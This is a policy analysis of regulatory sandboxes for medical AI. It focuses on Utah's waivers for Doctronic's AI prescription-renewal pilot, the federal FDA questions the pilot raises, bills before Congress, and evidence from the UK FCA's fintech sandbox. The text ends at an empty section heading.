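# What regulatory sandboxes reveal about testing high-stakes AI under state waivers

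## What a regulatory sandbox is and why states use it for medical AI

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a firm tests a product on real customers for a limited time, under altered rules and a regulator's supervision. The name comes from software, where programmers run untried code in a sealed environment so that its failures do no damage. In a regulatory sandbox, failures can harm customers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the United Kingdom, gave an early official description of the idea in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), calling it a "safe space" where businesses can test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". US states have since extended the idea from finance to legal services and medicine. In Utah, a company called Doctronic is testing software that renews prescriptions, a task that state law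 otherwise reserves for licensed clinicians.

### The five parts

Sandboxes vary considerably, but they share five features: relief from a rule, screening of entrants, limits on exposure, monitoring, and a set end date followed by a decision.

Firms apply to a regulatory sandbox for relief from laws or rules. Utah grants this relief through a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract between a company, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Utah AI office) and the agency that regulates the activity. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the agreement permits a company to use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. The company must still follow every law that the contract does not modify. The head of the relevant agency, most often the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign the agreement, according to the Utah AI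 office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Because the relief goes to named firms rather than a whole industry, someone has to choose the firms. The FCA has five entry criteria: the product must fall within its remit, be a genuine innovation, benefit consumers, be ready to test and need the regulator's support. A Utah applicant must show technical skill, enough money to meet its obligations, a plan to monitor and reduce risks, a suitably limited test, and potential benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" those risks. That last standard is low, perhaps necessarily, because the test is supposed to supply the missing evidence, but it makes everything that happens after admission more important.

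Limits on exposure determine how many people a mistake can harm and how badly. An agreement in Utah must specify limits on scope, which under the Utah Code may include the number and type of users and the geographic area. In medicine, the tighter limits tend to be on what the system may do. Each of Utah's prescribing pilots has a formulary, the list of drugs the system may renew or prescribe. The formularies for the renewal pilots range from roughly 20 to 200 drugs, and none includes a controlled substance. Nolla Health's acne software may treat only mild cases in adults, and only with drugs applied to the skin.

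The regulator monitors companies during the test. The FCA assigns each firm a case officer. Companies in Utah's programme file monthly reports, and the statute requires the Utah AI office to audit them regularly while an agreement is in force.

The British and Utah programmes differ in what happens when a test ends. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, British firms normally test for about six months and submit a final report within three months of finishing. A firm whose test succeeds can apply for full authorisation. Utah allows 12 months and up to two extensions of 12 months each, for a maximum of three years. After that the relief stops and the old rule applies again, unless the legislature or the licensing agency has changed it. Utah has no ordinary licence for a company whose software prescribes, so the company's future depends on a new rule being written before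 its time runs out.

### Restricted licences, no-action letters and waivers

Regulators relax rules in three main ways, which suit firms in different legal positions.

A restricted licence lets a firm carry on a regulated activity, but only within the agreed test. In 2015, the FCA discussed the example of automated investment advice. A limited number of consumers would use the platform, and human advisers would review each piece of advice before any transaction went through. A start-up without authorisation could run that trial under a restricted licence, meeting requirements proportionate to the test, and later apply to have the restrictions lifted.

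A no-action letter is a regulator's statement that it does not intend to act against a firm for a described practice. It helps a firm that already holds a licence and is unsure how the regulator will react to something new. For example, a licensed broker testing a blockchain-based trading tool might ask for a letter covering the months of the trial. In 2015 the FCA planned to issue such letters only where it was reasonably satisfied that the test broke no requirement. The letter restrains only the regulator, and the FCA tells applicants on its *Regulatory Sandbox* page that it does not limit their liabilities to consumers.

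A waiver goes further, because the regulator promises not to apply, or not to enforce, a named rule against a named firm for a set period. A firm needs one when its test would plainly break the rule. One example is Doctronic's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was still labelled a draft when the parties signed it in October 2025. In it, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take enforcement action for "unlawful conduct" under the state's licensing statute, a category that includes practising without a licence, when Doctronic's software authorises a renewal within the terms of the pilot. The promise also covers clinicians who serve as the named prescriber for those renewals without dealing with the patient.

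A regulator can waive only its own rules, so the FCA cannot set aside national law and Utah cannot set aside federal law. This limit is especially important in medicine, because the states and the federal government split authority over it in the United States.

### Who governs medicine in the United States

States regulate the people who practise medicine. The Federation of State Medical Boards, in a passage that LexBlog reproduced, traces this authority to the Tenth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which states make laws to protect their citizens' health and safety. Each state decides who may hold a medical licence, what counts as practising medicine, and which acts fall within each profession's "scope of practice". States change these rules fairly often. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic pointed out that the state had in recent years extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners,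 psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants, partly to reduce doctors' workload.

Medical boards oversee professional standards, and their powers vary by state. Many can investigate complaints and fine a doctor or revoke a licence. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (the medical board) has an advisory role, while the Division of Professional Licensing handles enforcement. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), reminding the members that the board serves "in an advisory capacity".

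The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, and some software counts as a device. Many devices need premarket review, in which the FDA examines them before a company may sell them.

Prescribing depends on both federal and state law. Under the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law", and states license practitioners. The pharmacist may refill a prescription as often as the prescriber has authorised. Once those refills run out, the patient needs a renewal, which is a new authorisation to continue the same drug. Pharmacists typically cannot provide one themselves (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Doctronic's software is meant to take over the decision to renew.

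### Why prescribing software fits neither model

Medical licensing is designed for people, who study for years, train under supervision, sit standard examinations and can lose their licence for bad conduct. Software has no degree to check or career to lose, and examinations are less effective at screening it. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that a generative model, a type of AI that produces text in response to open-ended requests, may excel at test questions and still invent facts, tell users what they want to hear or behave unpredictably with real patients.

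Device regulation works well for a tool with one job, such as a program that reads a certain type of scan, because a reviewer can measure its performance on a finite set of tasks. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow purposes, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). The approach fits generative models less well, because one model can interpret laboratory results, suggest a dose and counsel the patient in one conversation. Responsibility for a generative model may also be split among several companies. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, gave the example of a product that one company builds, another adjusts for medical use and others extend with add-ons. Bressman wrote that, as of April 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative model.

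Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is the practice of medicine and therefore the state's to regulate. Bressman replied that the software meets the definition of a device in the FDA's own guidance. A bill before Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), would count an AI system as a licensed practitioner if a state statute authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had also approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill would involve both authorities, which Utah's pilots have not done. The fact that it was proposed suggests the present law is unsettled at best.

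### Why states reach for a sandbox

Sandboxes appeal to states that want to try such software partly because the rules most directly in the way are the states' own. The Utah AI office says clinical projects make up a large part of its programme because medicine is so heavily regulated and the tools can now do far more than the rules were written to cover. It describes its main purpose as gathering evidence, with pilots meant to show whether a rule needs updating and what the new version should be.

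Legislators could skip this step and write a permanent rule, but they would have to guess at the standard. In Tanner's article, Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95 per cent accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, or 80, or 70, and said that nobody knows. Waiting for the federal government is not an obvious solution either, since it has no comprehensive framework for medical AI. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026.

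Access to care is the other reason states use sandboxes for medical AI. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal, which also put the national cost of patients not taking their medicines as prescribed at $100 billion to $300 billion a year. Both figures come from the applicant. The shortage is a fair argument for automating routine work. The cost figure is a weaker argument, because a lapsed prescription is only one of many reasons patients stop taking their medicines.

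Opponents object to discovering AI's risks by using it on patients, though they do not deny the shortage. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. Bressman wanted a central authority to apply common standards first, with risks "measured before deployment, not discovered after harm occurs". Sandboxes are based on the assumption that some of those risks become visible only in use, and that close supervision can catch them while they are still small.

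### How the idea spread

The British government's chief scientific adviser recommended a sandbox for financial technology, ministers took up the idea in the March 2015 Budget, and the FCA opened its programme in 2016. US states began setting up their own finance sandboxes in 2018, and by early 2021 Arizona, Nevada, Wyoming, Florida and West Virginia had them, according to the American Action Forum's *Utah Regulatory Sandbox Proposal Is First of its Kind* (2021). Utah opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020, and in March 2021 its governor signed a law creating the first state programme for businesses in every industry. The legislature added the Utah AI office in 2024. The office's early agreements covered a mental health app that schools could offer to teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. In January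 2026 the state announced the Doctronic pilot for AI prescribing. In October 2026 it approved three more clinical pilots, including one for software that issues first prescriptions for acne. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported that all three could eventually run without human review.

### Four tests

Whether any of this is wise depends on four things: consumer protection, learning, capture and competition among states.

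A sandbox protects consumers if the people who use the product fare at least as well as they would have under the ordinary rule, and if someone notices and fixes the problem when they don't. The comparison has to be with the care patients would actually have received, which ranges from seeing a careful doctor to getting a prescription renewal two weeks late.

Learning from a sandbox means getting evidence good enough to settle what the permanent rule should be. The American Action Forum argued that when a company grows under a waiver without harming consumers, regulators can cut the rule back. That follows only if regulators would have seen the harm, because poor reporting can make a pilot that injured people look like one that didn't.

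Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public's. Sandboxes raise this concern because officials pick a firm, negotiate its conditions and then rely heavily on its reports. In Utah, the applicant may propose its own safety benchmarks, although the Utah AI office and the licensing agency must approve them. Brian Knight of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that a sandbox must benefit a firm to attract it, and that the benefit may disadvantage every competitor. Doctors, who sit on the medical board, also have a stake because prescribing is their work.

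Attracting business was one aim of sandboxes from early on. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority wrote of keeping the country Europe's leading centre for financial technology, and Utah's 2021 law was meant to encourage companies to relocate. A state can compete for companies by making quick decisions and setting clear conditions, or by requiring fewer safeguards. Competition becomes a race to the bottom when states attract business by weakening protections below the level they would otherwise choose.

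## What a state can waive and what federal law still covers

The Utah AI office can relax only Utah's rules, so a prescribing pilot must also comply with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (the Act), the 1938 statute under which the FDA regulates drugs and devices. Several legal scholars doubt that Utah's pilots comply. Utah and Doctronic answer that prescribing is for the state to regulate, and the FDA has not said who is right.

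### What Utah's statute allows

The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149* (2024) gave the office its power to grant waivers. Any person or company that uses AI in the state, or wants to, may apply. The statute does not list laws that are off limits, but to waive a rule the office needs the consent of whoever administers it, so it could not waive a licensing requirement over the objections of the Division of Professional Licensing.

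The 2024 text defined regulatory mitigation mostly in terms of penalties. An agreement could set when a company had to compensate users, how long it had to fix a violation before facing a penalty, and how far the state would reduce civil fines. A catch-all clause covered other terms suited to the technology. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which took effect on 6 May, rewrote the definition. An agreement now expressly permits a company to use AI despite a law that might impede that use, and the definition no longer mentions compensation. Doctronic signed its contract in October 2025, under the older, vaguer wording.

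The same amendments let a company get two extensions instead of one. They also let the office make agreements with the courts, local governments and state-funded schools and universities. The office can now sign a "joint interpretation agreement" too, which clarifies how a rule applies to a product without suspending the rule. Legislators removed the office's duties to work with companies on benchmarks, to assess outcomes, and to write general rules on admission, data use and cybersecurity. Instead, each agreement must now specify what the company tells consumers and what it reports to the office. That may protect people just as well, but much more depends on how carefully officials negotiate each agreement.

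Under the Utah Code, the office may end an agreement, and with it the company's relief, at any time and for any reason. A company that breaks the terms faces the ordinary civil and criminal penalties. Signing an agreement is not state approval or endorsement. Nolla Health described its position more confidently, saying in a press release that it had secured regulatory authorisation for AI-based first prescriptions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

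Companies must request an extension at least 30 days before their current term ends. Doctronic's 12-month pilot launched in January 2026, so if the term runs from the launch, the company's request is due in December.

### Why the waiver stops at federal law

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. States control their own enforcement, and the federal government generally cannot order state officials to enforce a federal statute. Utah can therefore promise that its licensing division will not act against Doctronic, but the promise does not bind the FDA. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that state waivers do not automatically make the use of unproven medical technology "lawful at the federal level".

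Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter on drug safety, told readers that the FDA does not oversee Doctronic's programme. The agency is not currently doing so, but it has legal authority over medical software and uses it regularly. *Federal action could unlock AI's power for millions of patients* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices. In August 2026 it authorised a robotic system that draws blood (Holland & Knight, 2026). Whether the same authority covers software that prescribes is still disputed.

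### Whether prescribing software is a device

Under the Act, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended for use in diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease. Software can qualify, depending on its intended use, and a company's own account of its product is important evidence of that use. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a description of Doctronic's system as a "comprehensive medical assessment" that follows the same decision-making process as a licensed physician. A system that assesses someone with high blood pressure and decides whether to continue their medication looks very much like a tool for treating disease.

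Gerke reached a similar view in a 2026 *New England Journal of Medicine* article with Ravi Parikh of Emory University and Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School. They wrote that the software "should probably be considered a device", as quoted in Worst Pills, Best Pills. If they are right, Doctronic would typically need premarket review, which Gerke said applies even to products in the pilot stage. The software does not appear to have had that review.

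The most obvious way out is an exemption for clinical decision support, which Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software escapes the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
- It supports or advises a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
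- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so need not rely primarily on the software.

The last two conditions assume that a clinician makes the decision, but autonomous AI removes that clinician. During the first phase of a pilot, when a doctor approves every renewal, a company could argue that its software only makes recommendations. Tanner reported that Doctronic was still in that phase in early November 2026. Even in that phase the argument is weak, because the chatbot also questions patients directly and was always meant to work without prior review. Once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, the exemption seems unlikely to apply.

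The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images. Nolla Health's acne software chooses among treatments using photographs of the patient's face, which seem likely to count as medical images. If they do, the software would not qualify even if a dermatologist checked every case.

Utah officials have also made the exemption harder to invoke. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argued that Doctronic should drop some of its liability disclaimers because it was, in functional terms, "exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. A company whose software exercises clinical judgment cannot easily maintain that the software merely supports someone else's. The description also does not fit administrative software, such as billing and scheduling tools, which the Act excludes too.

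### Whether software may issue a prescription

Even if the software were cleared as a device, the Act would still require a prescription to come from "a practitioner licensed by law". On Gerke's plain reading, the practitioner must be a licensed human, so the law probably requires a clinician to be involved in each decision. Nolla's pilot raises the issue even more directly than Doctronic's, because its patients have no earlier doctor's prescription for the software to continue.

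Utah's best reply rests on the word "licensed". The Act leaves licensing to the states, which have repeatedly expanded who may prescribe. If Utah licensed software to prescribe, it could argue that the software was a practitioner licensed by law. Bressman told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), that the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human, whatever people called it.

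Utah has promised not to punish Doctronic for unlicensed practice, but that promise does not make Doctronic licensed. A state that wanted a stronger legal position would have to create a licence. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act memo* (2026) promotes a model bill that would do this for autonomous systems, on the theory that states are sovereign over the practice of medicine. Such a law would give a state a reasonable argument about who counts as a prescriber, but the software could still be a medical device, and the FDA could still require premarket review.

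Doctronic's contract contains another possible answer, which is to put a clinician's name on each renewal so that, on paper, a licensed practitioner issues the prescription. But the contract allows this even when the clinician has had no dealings with the patient, and a court might doubt that someone who never saw a request had authorised it. The problem hardly arises while a doctor approves each renewal in advance. It becomes serious when that approval stops, which is also when the pilot starts to test what Utah most wants to know.

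Some of the risk falls on pharmacies, which are not parties to the agreement. Under the Act, dispensing a drug without a valid prescription makes the drug "misbranded", so the violation would occur at the pharmacy. Prescriptions also cross state lines. The law firm Quarles, in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, asked how a pharmacist in another state should treat a renewal that software issued in Utah, and whether the record would show that software was involved. Most state laws assume a human prescriber, and some states are making that explicit. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title.

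Utah officials point out that patients already get refills without a prescriber's approval. A Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug that the patient is taking, for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed, and most states have a similar rule. This is a fair point about everyday practice, especially as the Act has no obvious exception for such refills and the FDA appears to tolerate them. It is less convincing as a precedent for autonomous AI, because a licensed pharmacist makes the decision and the supply is usually short. Officials at the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in their memorandum that comparisons with pharmacists and emergency departments were "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model".

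### The practice-of-medicine argument

Utah and Doctronic also argue more broadly that prescribing is the practice of medicine and so is for the states to regulate. If that argument succeeded, most of these details would be irrelevant. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company tries "not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side".

The argument has a basis in federal law. Congress specified that the Act does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or use a legally marketed device for any condition, and the FDA has traditionally avoided telling doctors how to treat their patients. Even Bressman, who opposes Utah's approach to the pilot, thinks a generative model is more like a human practitioner than a medical device.

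But state and federal regulation often cover different aspects of the same treatment. A surgeon's decision to operate is the practice of medicine, and the robot the surgeon uses is still a device. Trained staff ordinarily draw blood, yet the FDA treated the machine that does it as a product within its authority. The Act's protection for practitioners also requires a practitioner and a legally marketed device, and Doctronic's software has neither a licence nor, so far, the FDA's authorisation. Utah has good grounds for saying that states decide who may prescribe, but the FDA may still have authority over a product that a company builds to do the prescribing.

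Gerke, Parikh and Cohen do not reject automated renewals altogether. Gerke told the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that such programmes may meaningfully help some patients keep taking their medicines, but she wants clinicians to remain involved because people's health changes. She also said that the Utah pilot "might be a violation", depending on how the FDA interprets the Act. The article therefore makes a strong case that federal law applies, and a more tentative one that Doctronic has broken it.

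### What the FDA has said and done

The FDA has neither approved the Utah pilots nor tried to stop them. In April 2026, Bressman wrote that the agency had not commented publicly on Doctronic's pilot and that, according to the company, the two had not been in contact. Three months later, Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the agency's permission. An FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. The spokesperson did not say whether Doctronic needed authorisation.

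The FDA has said more about the general problem in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, published on 18 August 2026. According to Holland & Knight, the agency is considering a framework based on what a device does and what could happen if its output is wrong. Under such a framework, software that renews prescriptions for a well-tolerated drug might face a lighter review than software that starts a new treatment. The agency also asked how to monitor products after launch and how to treat products built on another company's model.

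The paper suggests that the FDA expects to regulate at least some generative AI as devices, but it imposes no requirements. The ASCO Post noted that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and the comment period ended only on 19 October. Decisions may also fall to new leadership. In August, President Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a White House domestic policy official, as FDA commissioner, according to Alston & Bird's *Health Care Week in Review* (2026).

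The FDA's inaction is especially important because it is difficult for anyone else to enforce the Act or make the agency do so. Congress reserved enforcement almost entirely for the federal government, so neither a patient nor a medical association can sue Doctronic simply for violating the Act. Courts also generally refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce, a rule the Supreme Court established in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). The prisoners in that case had asked the FDA to stop states from using approved drugs for lethal injection, a purpose the agency had not approved. In another passage that Worst Pills, Best Pills quoted, Gerke, Parikh and Cohen write that "nothing will happen" if the FDA does not act against Doctronic.

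Lowell Schiller, a former FDA counsel, has compared Utah to the states that allowed medical marijuana. Those states licensed growers and dispensaries for years while federal law banned the drug. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) that state permission did not make it legal under federal law, and the businesses depended on federal officials mostly leaving them alone. Those officials could change their approach. In 2013, the Justice Department advised prosecutors to concentrate on other priorities where states regulated marijuana strictly, but it withdrew the advice in 2018.

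The comparison with marijuana explains how a company can operate openly while its federal legality remains in doubt, but it is imperfect. The ban on marijuana was explicit, while the status of prescribing software is still open to argument, which favours Doctronic. But Doctronic lacks a protection that marijuana businesses have had. Since 2014, Congress has repeatedly barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana programmes. Nothing similar prevents the FDA from acting against a prescribing company, and the agency could change its approach with a warning letter.

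A state could reduce this uncertainty by asking the FDA for its view before a pilot begins. Utah's statute requires the AI office to consult the relevant state agencies about the terms of an agreement, but does not require it to consult the FDA.

### Proposals in Congress

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), sponsored by Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, would let software prescribe drugs if both a state statute and the FDA authorised it. ABC News, in *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), described the bill as clarifying existing law, a reading that would suit Utah, whereas Gerke described it as changing the law. Doctronic would probably not qualify currently, because it lacks FDA authorisation and a promise not to enforce a licensing law may not count as authorisation by statute.

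Quarles suggested that the bill could displace state programmes such as Utah's, but noted that it would preserve a role for the states. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2025, and it was still there in April 2026.

Quarles saw another possible conflict in a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to identify and eliminate state laws that obstruct a uniform national framework for AI. The order cannot amend the Act, and it seems a less serious threat to Utah. The state is removing an obstacle to AI companies, which fits the administration's general approach even if it adds to the differences among states.

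Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, a physician who chairs the Senate health committee, has focused on how the FDA reviews new technology. In February 2026 the committee published a report on modernising the agency, including its policies on AI and clinical decision support. Cassidy complained that "unnecessary bottlenecks" were delaying products, the College of American Pathologists reported in *FDA modernization proposals target AI, digital tools*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the committee wanted the FDA to match its review of digital products, including AI, to their risks.

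Cassidy followed this in October with a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which has no legal force because legislators circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The February report points towards quicker federal review of lower-risk tools. Quicker review would make it more reasonable to expect a company like Doctronic to go through the FDA, because critics usually complain that premarket review is slow and poorly suited to software.

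The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025, would create a federal sandbox that could cover AI in any industry. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal regulations that impede its product, explaining the expected benefits and how it planned to manage the risks. The office would send the request to the agency responsible for the rule, but could overturn a refusal on appeal. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total, compared with a maximum of three in Utah.

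Cruz argues that rules written before modern AI hold back useful products and that the United States must stay ahead of China. He also says that companies in a sandbox would still have to obey other laws. Supporters can also argue from Utah's experience that a federal waiver could replace the present silence with written conditions, so that companies, pharmacists and patients knew which rules applied.

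Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, mainly argue in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation* (2026) that Cruz's bill would create "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of promoting innovation. Their criticism is especially strong in medicine because of the bill's appeal procedure. A White House policy office could overrule the agency that employs the medical reviewers, whereas Utah's AI office cannot grant a waiver unless the licensing agency agrees.

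But the bill might do less for prescribing software than either side assumes. Congress wrote the premarket review and prescriber requirements into the Act itself, so a waiver that covered only agency regulations would leave both in place. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Like H.R. 238, it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

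## Screening entrants and protecting customers: the record in finance

Finance has the longest record of any field that uses regulatory sandboxes. The record includes the FCA's programme, its American imitators, and a no-action letter that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (the Bureau), a US federal agency, gave an AI lender in 2017. It shows fairly clearly what these regulators did to protect customers, but much less clearly how the customers fared.

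### How the FCA chooses firms and limits their tests

The FCA at first admitted firms in cohorts, groups that tested over the same period. It received 146 applications for the first two cohorts and accepted 50, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Of those 50 firms, 41 had tested or were testing by then. The other nine dropped out for reasons such as failing to reach an agreement with a partner they needed. The FCA (2026) later reported 55 acceptances for the same two cohorts in answer to a freedom of information request, without explaining the difference.

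By the end of 2023, firms had made 629 applications and the FCA had accepted 172. It accepted 16 of 52 in the year to March 2025 and 14 of 142 in the year to March 2026, although some of the latest applicants may still be waiting for a decision. That makes at least 823 applications and 202 acceptances, not counting the first three months of 2024.

The reasons for refusal suggest that the 10 per cent acceptance rate does not reflect strict safety screening. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, the two most common reasons in 2025–26 were that the firm did not need the sandbox's support (59 per cent of refusals) and that the product was not genuinely innovative (58 per cent). A safe product could fail on either ground. The FCA also chooses firms that can help it answer a particular question. In February 2026 it picked four of 20 applicants to test stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold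 a steady value, partly to see how its proposed rules would work in practice, according to Financial IT's *FCA Selects 4 Firms To Test Stablecoin Innovation In Its Regulatory Sandbox* (2026).

Ordinary financial law provides the more demanding safety check. Most start-ups need a restricted authorisation, and to get one they must meet the same basic conditions on competence and financial resources as any other applicant, though the FCA applies these in proportion to the test. By April 2019, 41 firms had obtained a restricted authorisation or a change to an existing one, according to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019). But start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance themselves often failed to meet the initial requirements for insurers, even for a small trial. Their main alternative was to sell policies underwritten by an established company.

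A restricted authorisation also limits exposure. The FCA can set legally binding limits on the number or type of customers, and a firm may test only up to the volumes in its agreed plan. Neither of the FCA's evaluations gives those volumes, so outsiders cannot work out how many people the tests put at risk.

### Safeguards, compensation and exit

The FCA and each firm then agree on safeguards for that particular test. Several firms wanted to send money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and back, and the FCA required many of them to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Another firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend them 95 per cent of its market value, interest-free. It had to hold more capital than the regulations required so that it could make those loans if homes did not sell. Laka, a bicycle insurer that based each month's charge on the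 claims it had paid, capped the premium so that no customer could receive an unexpectedly large bill.

Automated investment advice is the closest parallel to prescribing software, because the customer may act on a bad recommendation before anyone notices the error. In most of these tests, qualified advisers checked the algorithm's output, as in the FCA's 2015 example. One firm tested the whole process without an adviser stepping in by having its software send customers a report as soon as they had answered its questions. The firm told them not to act on the report until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable, which gave an adviser time to review it. Customers who followed this instruction never relied on unchecked advice.

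In its 2015 plan for the sandbox, the FCA considered several approaches to compensation. One, borrowed from clinical trials, would have let firms test only on people who gave informed consent after learning about the risks and the compensation available. Another would have made every firm cover all its customers' losses and prove it had the money. In practice, the FCA has tailored protection to each test. Customers of an authorised firm can also usually take an unresolved complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that can order the firm to pay.

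Every firm must also have an exit plan, so that it can close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Only one firm in the first two cohorts reported using its plan, and it did so because too few customers had signed up. The FCA reasonably counted this as a success, but closing a product that hardly anyone uses is much easier than closing one that thousands of people rely on.

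About 90 per cent of the firms that completed a test in the first cohort continued towards a wider launch, and around a third of those that tested changed their business model significantly before doing so. These changes are perhaps the better evidence that the tests were worth running, since they suggest that firms learned something from them.

### What the sandbox did for firms

The sandbox's effect on firms is difficult to measure because the FCA chooses which ones to admit, and those that do better than their rivals may have been better to begin with. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, dealt with this problem in two ways, using data on the money British financial technology firms raised between 2014 and mid-2019.

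First, they compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter in a later cohort. Since the FCA eventually chose both groups, this removes much of the difference in quality. The two groups had also followed similar funding trends before the first group entered. Second, they compared entrants with firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and the sex of the chief executive. The two methods gave nearly the same results. Entrants raised about 15 per cent (roughly $700,000) more capital. Their probability of raising any money rose by 50 per cent, so a firm with a 10 per cent chance would have had about a 15 per cent chance after entering.

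This is good evidence by the standards of the field, though the second comparison cannot account for factors the researchers did not observe, such as how promising the product was. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that entrants were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

The effect on funding was strongest in the first two quarters after entry and was small and statistically insignificant by the fourth. Because tests usually lasted about six months, much of the extra money must have arrived before investors could have seen a final result. Cornelli and colleagues interpret this as certification, meaning that investors take the FCA's decision to admit a firm as a sign that it is worth backing. The researchers also think the FCA's guidance helped, because firms whose chief executives had a background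 in financial law gained less from entry.

Interviews with firms support the certification explanation. For a doctoral dissertation, Fahy interviewed 21 small and medium-sized firms, 15 of which had taken part in the sandbox, and collected 32 questionnaires. Some firms found that acceptance made banks and insurers willing to work with them even before any test. In a Deloitte survey reported by FF News, some participants called acceptance a "badge of honour" that raised their standing with customers and investors. Yet many accepted firms never test. In wholesale finance, where firms do not deal directly with ordinary consumers, only 44 per cent of accepted firms went on to test, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*.

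This is a problem if people mistake admission for proof of safety. The FCA tries to prevent that mistake, at least in its newer programmes. It says that participation in its *Supercharged Sandbox*, which gives firms data and computing power to develop AI products, "does not indicate FCA approval, endorsement, or authorisation". But a disclaimer has limited effect when the regulator has publicly selected a firm and, as some firms told Fahy, has spoken to prospective partners on the firm's behalf.

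The FCA's own evaluation found that 76 per cent of the 24 firms in the first cohort were still active in the UK about two years later, compared with 57 per cent of the applicants it had rejected. This evidence is much weaker than the funding study's, because the FCA had presumably rejected the less promising firms. The FCA acknowledged that it could not know how each firm would have done without help. The evaluation also found that the FCA decided sandbox firms' applications for authorisation about 40 per cent faster than standard ones, but that figure leaves out the weeks of support those firms received before they applied.

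Fahy also found that the sandbox relaxed the rules less than its reputation suggests. Existing rules rarely made a test illegal, and the sandbox's main benefit was making testing cheaper. A third of the firms that answered the questionnaire wanted to enter to make sure they were complying with the law, twice as many as wanted cheaper, easier or quicker authorisation. Firms and officials settled most regulatory questions while negotiating the test plan, before any customer was involved.

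If officials learn most from the negotiations, they may not need to suspend rules or put customers at risk. Allen (2025) reports in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that a 2019 study of early sandboxes, by a United Nations office and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that regulators could resolve most of the questions that arose in them without a live test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for that study had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. But negotiations cannot reveal how real customers will behave, which is the main uncertainty for some products.

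### What happened to customers

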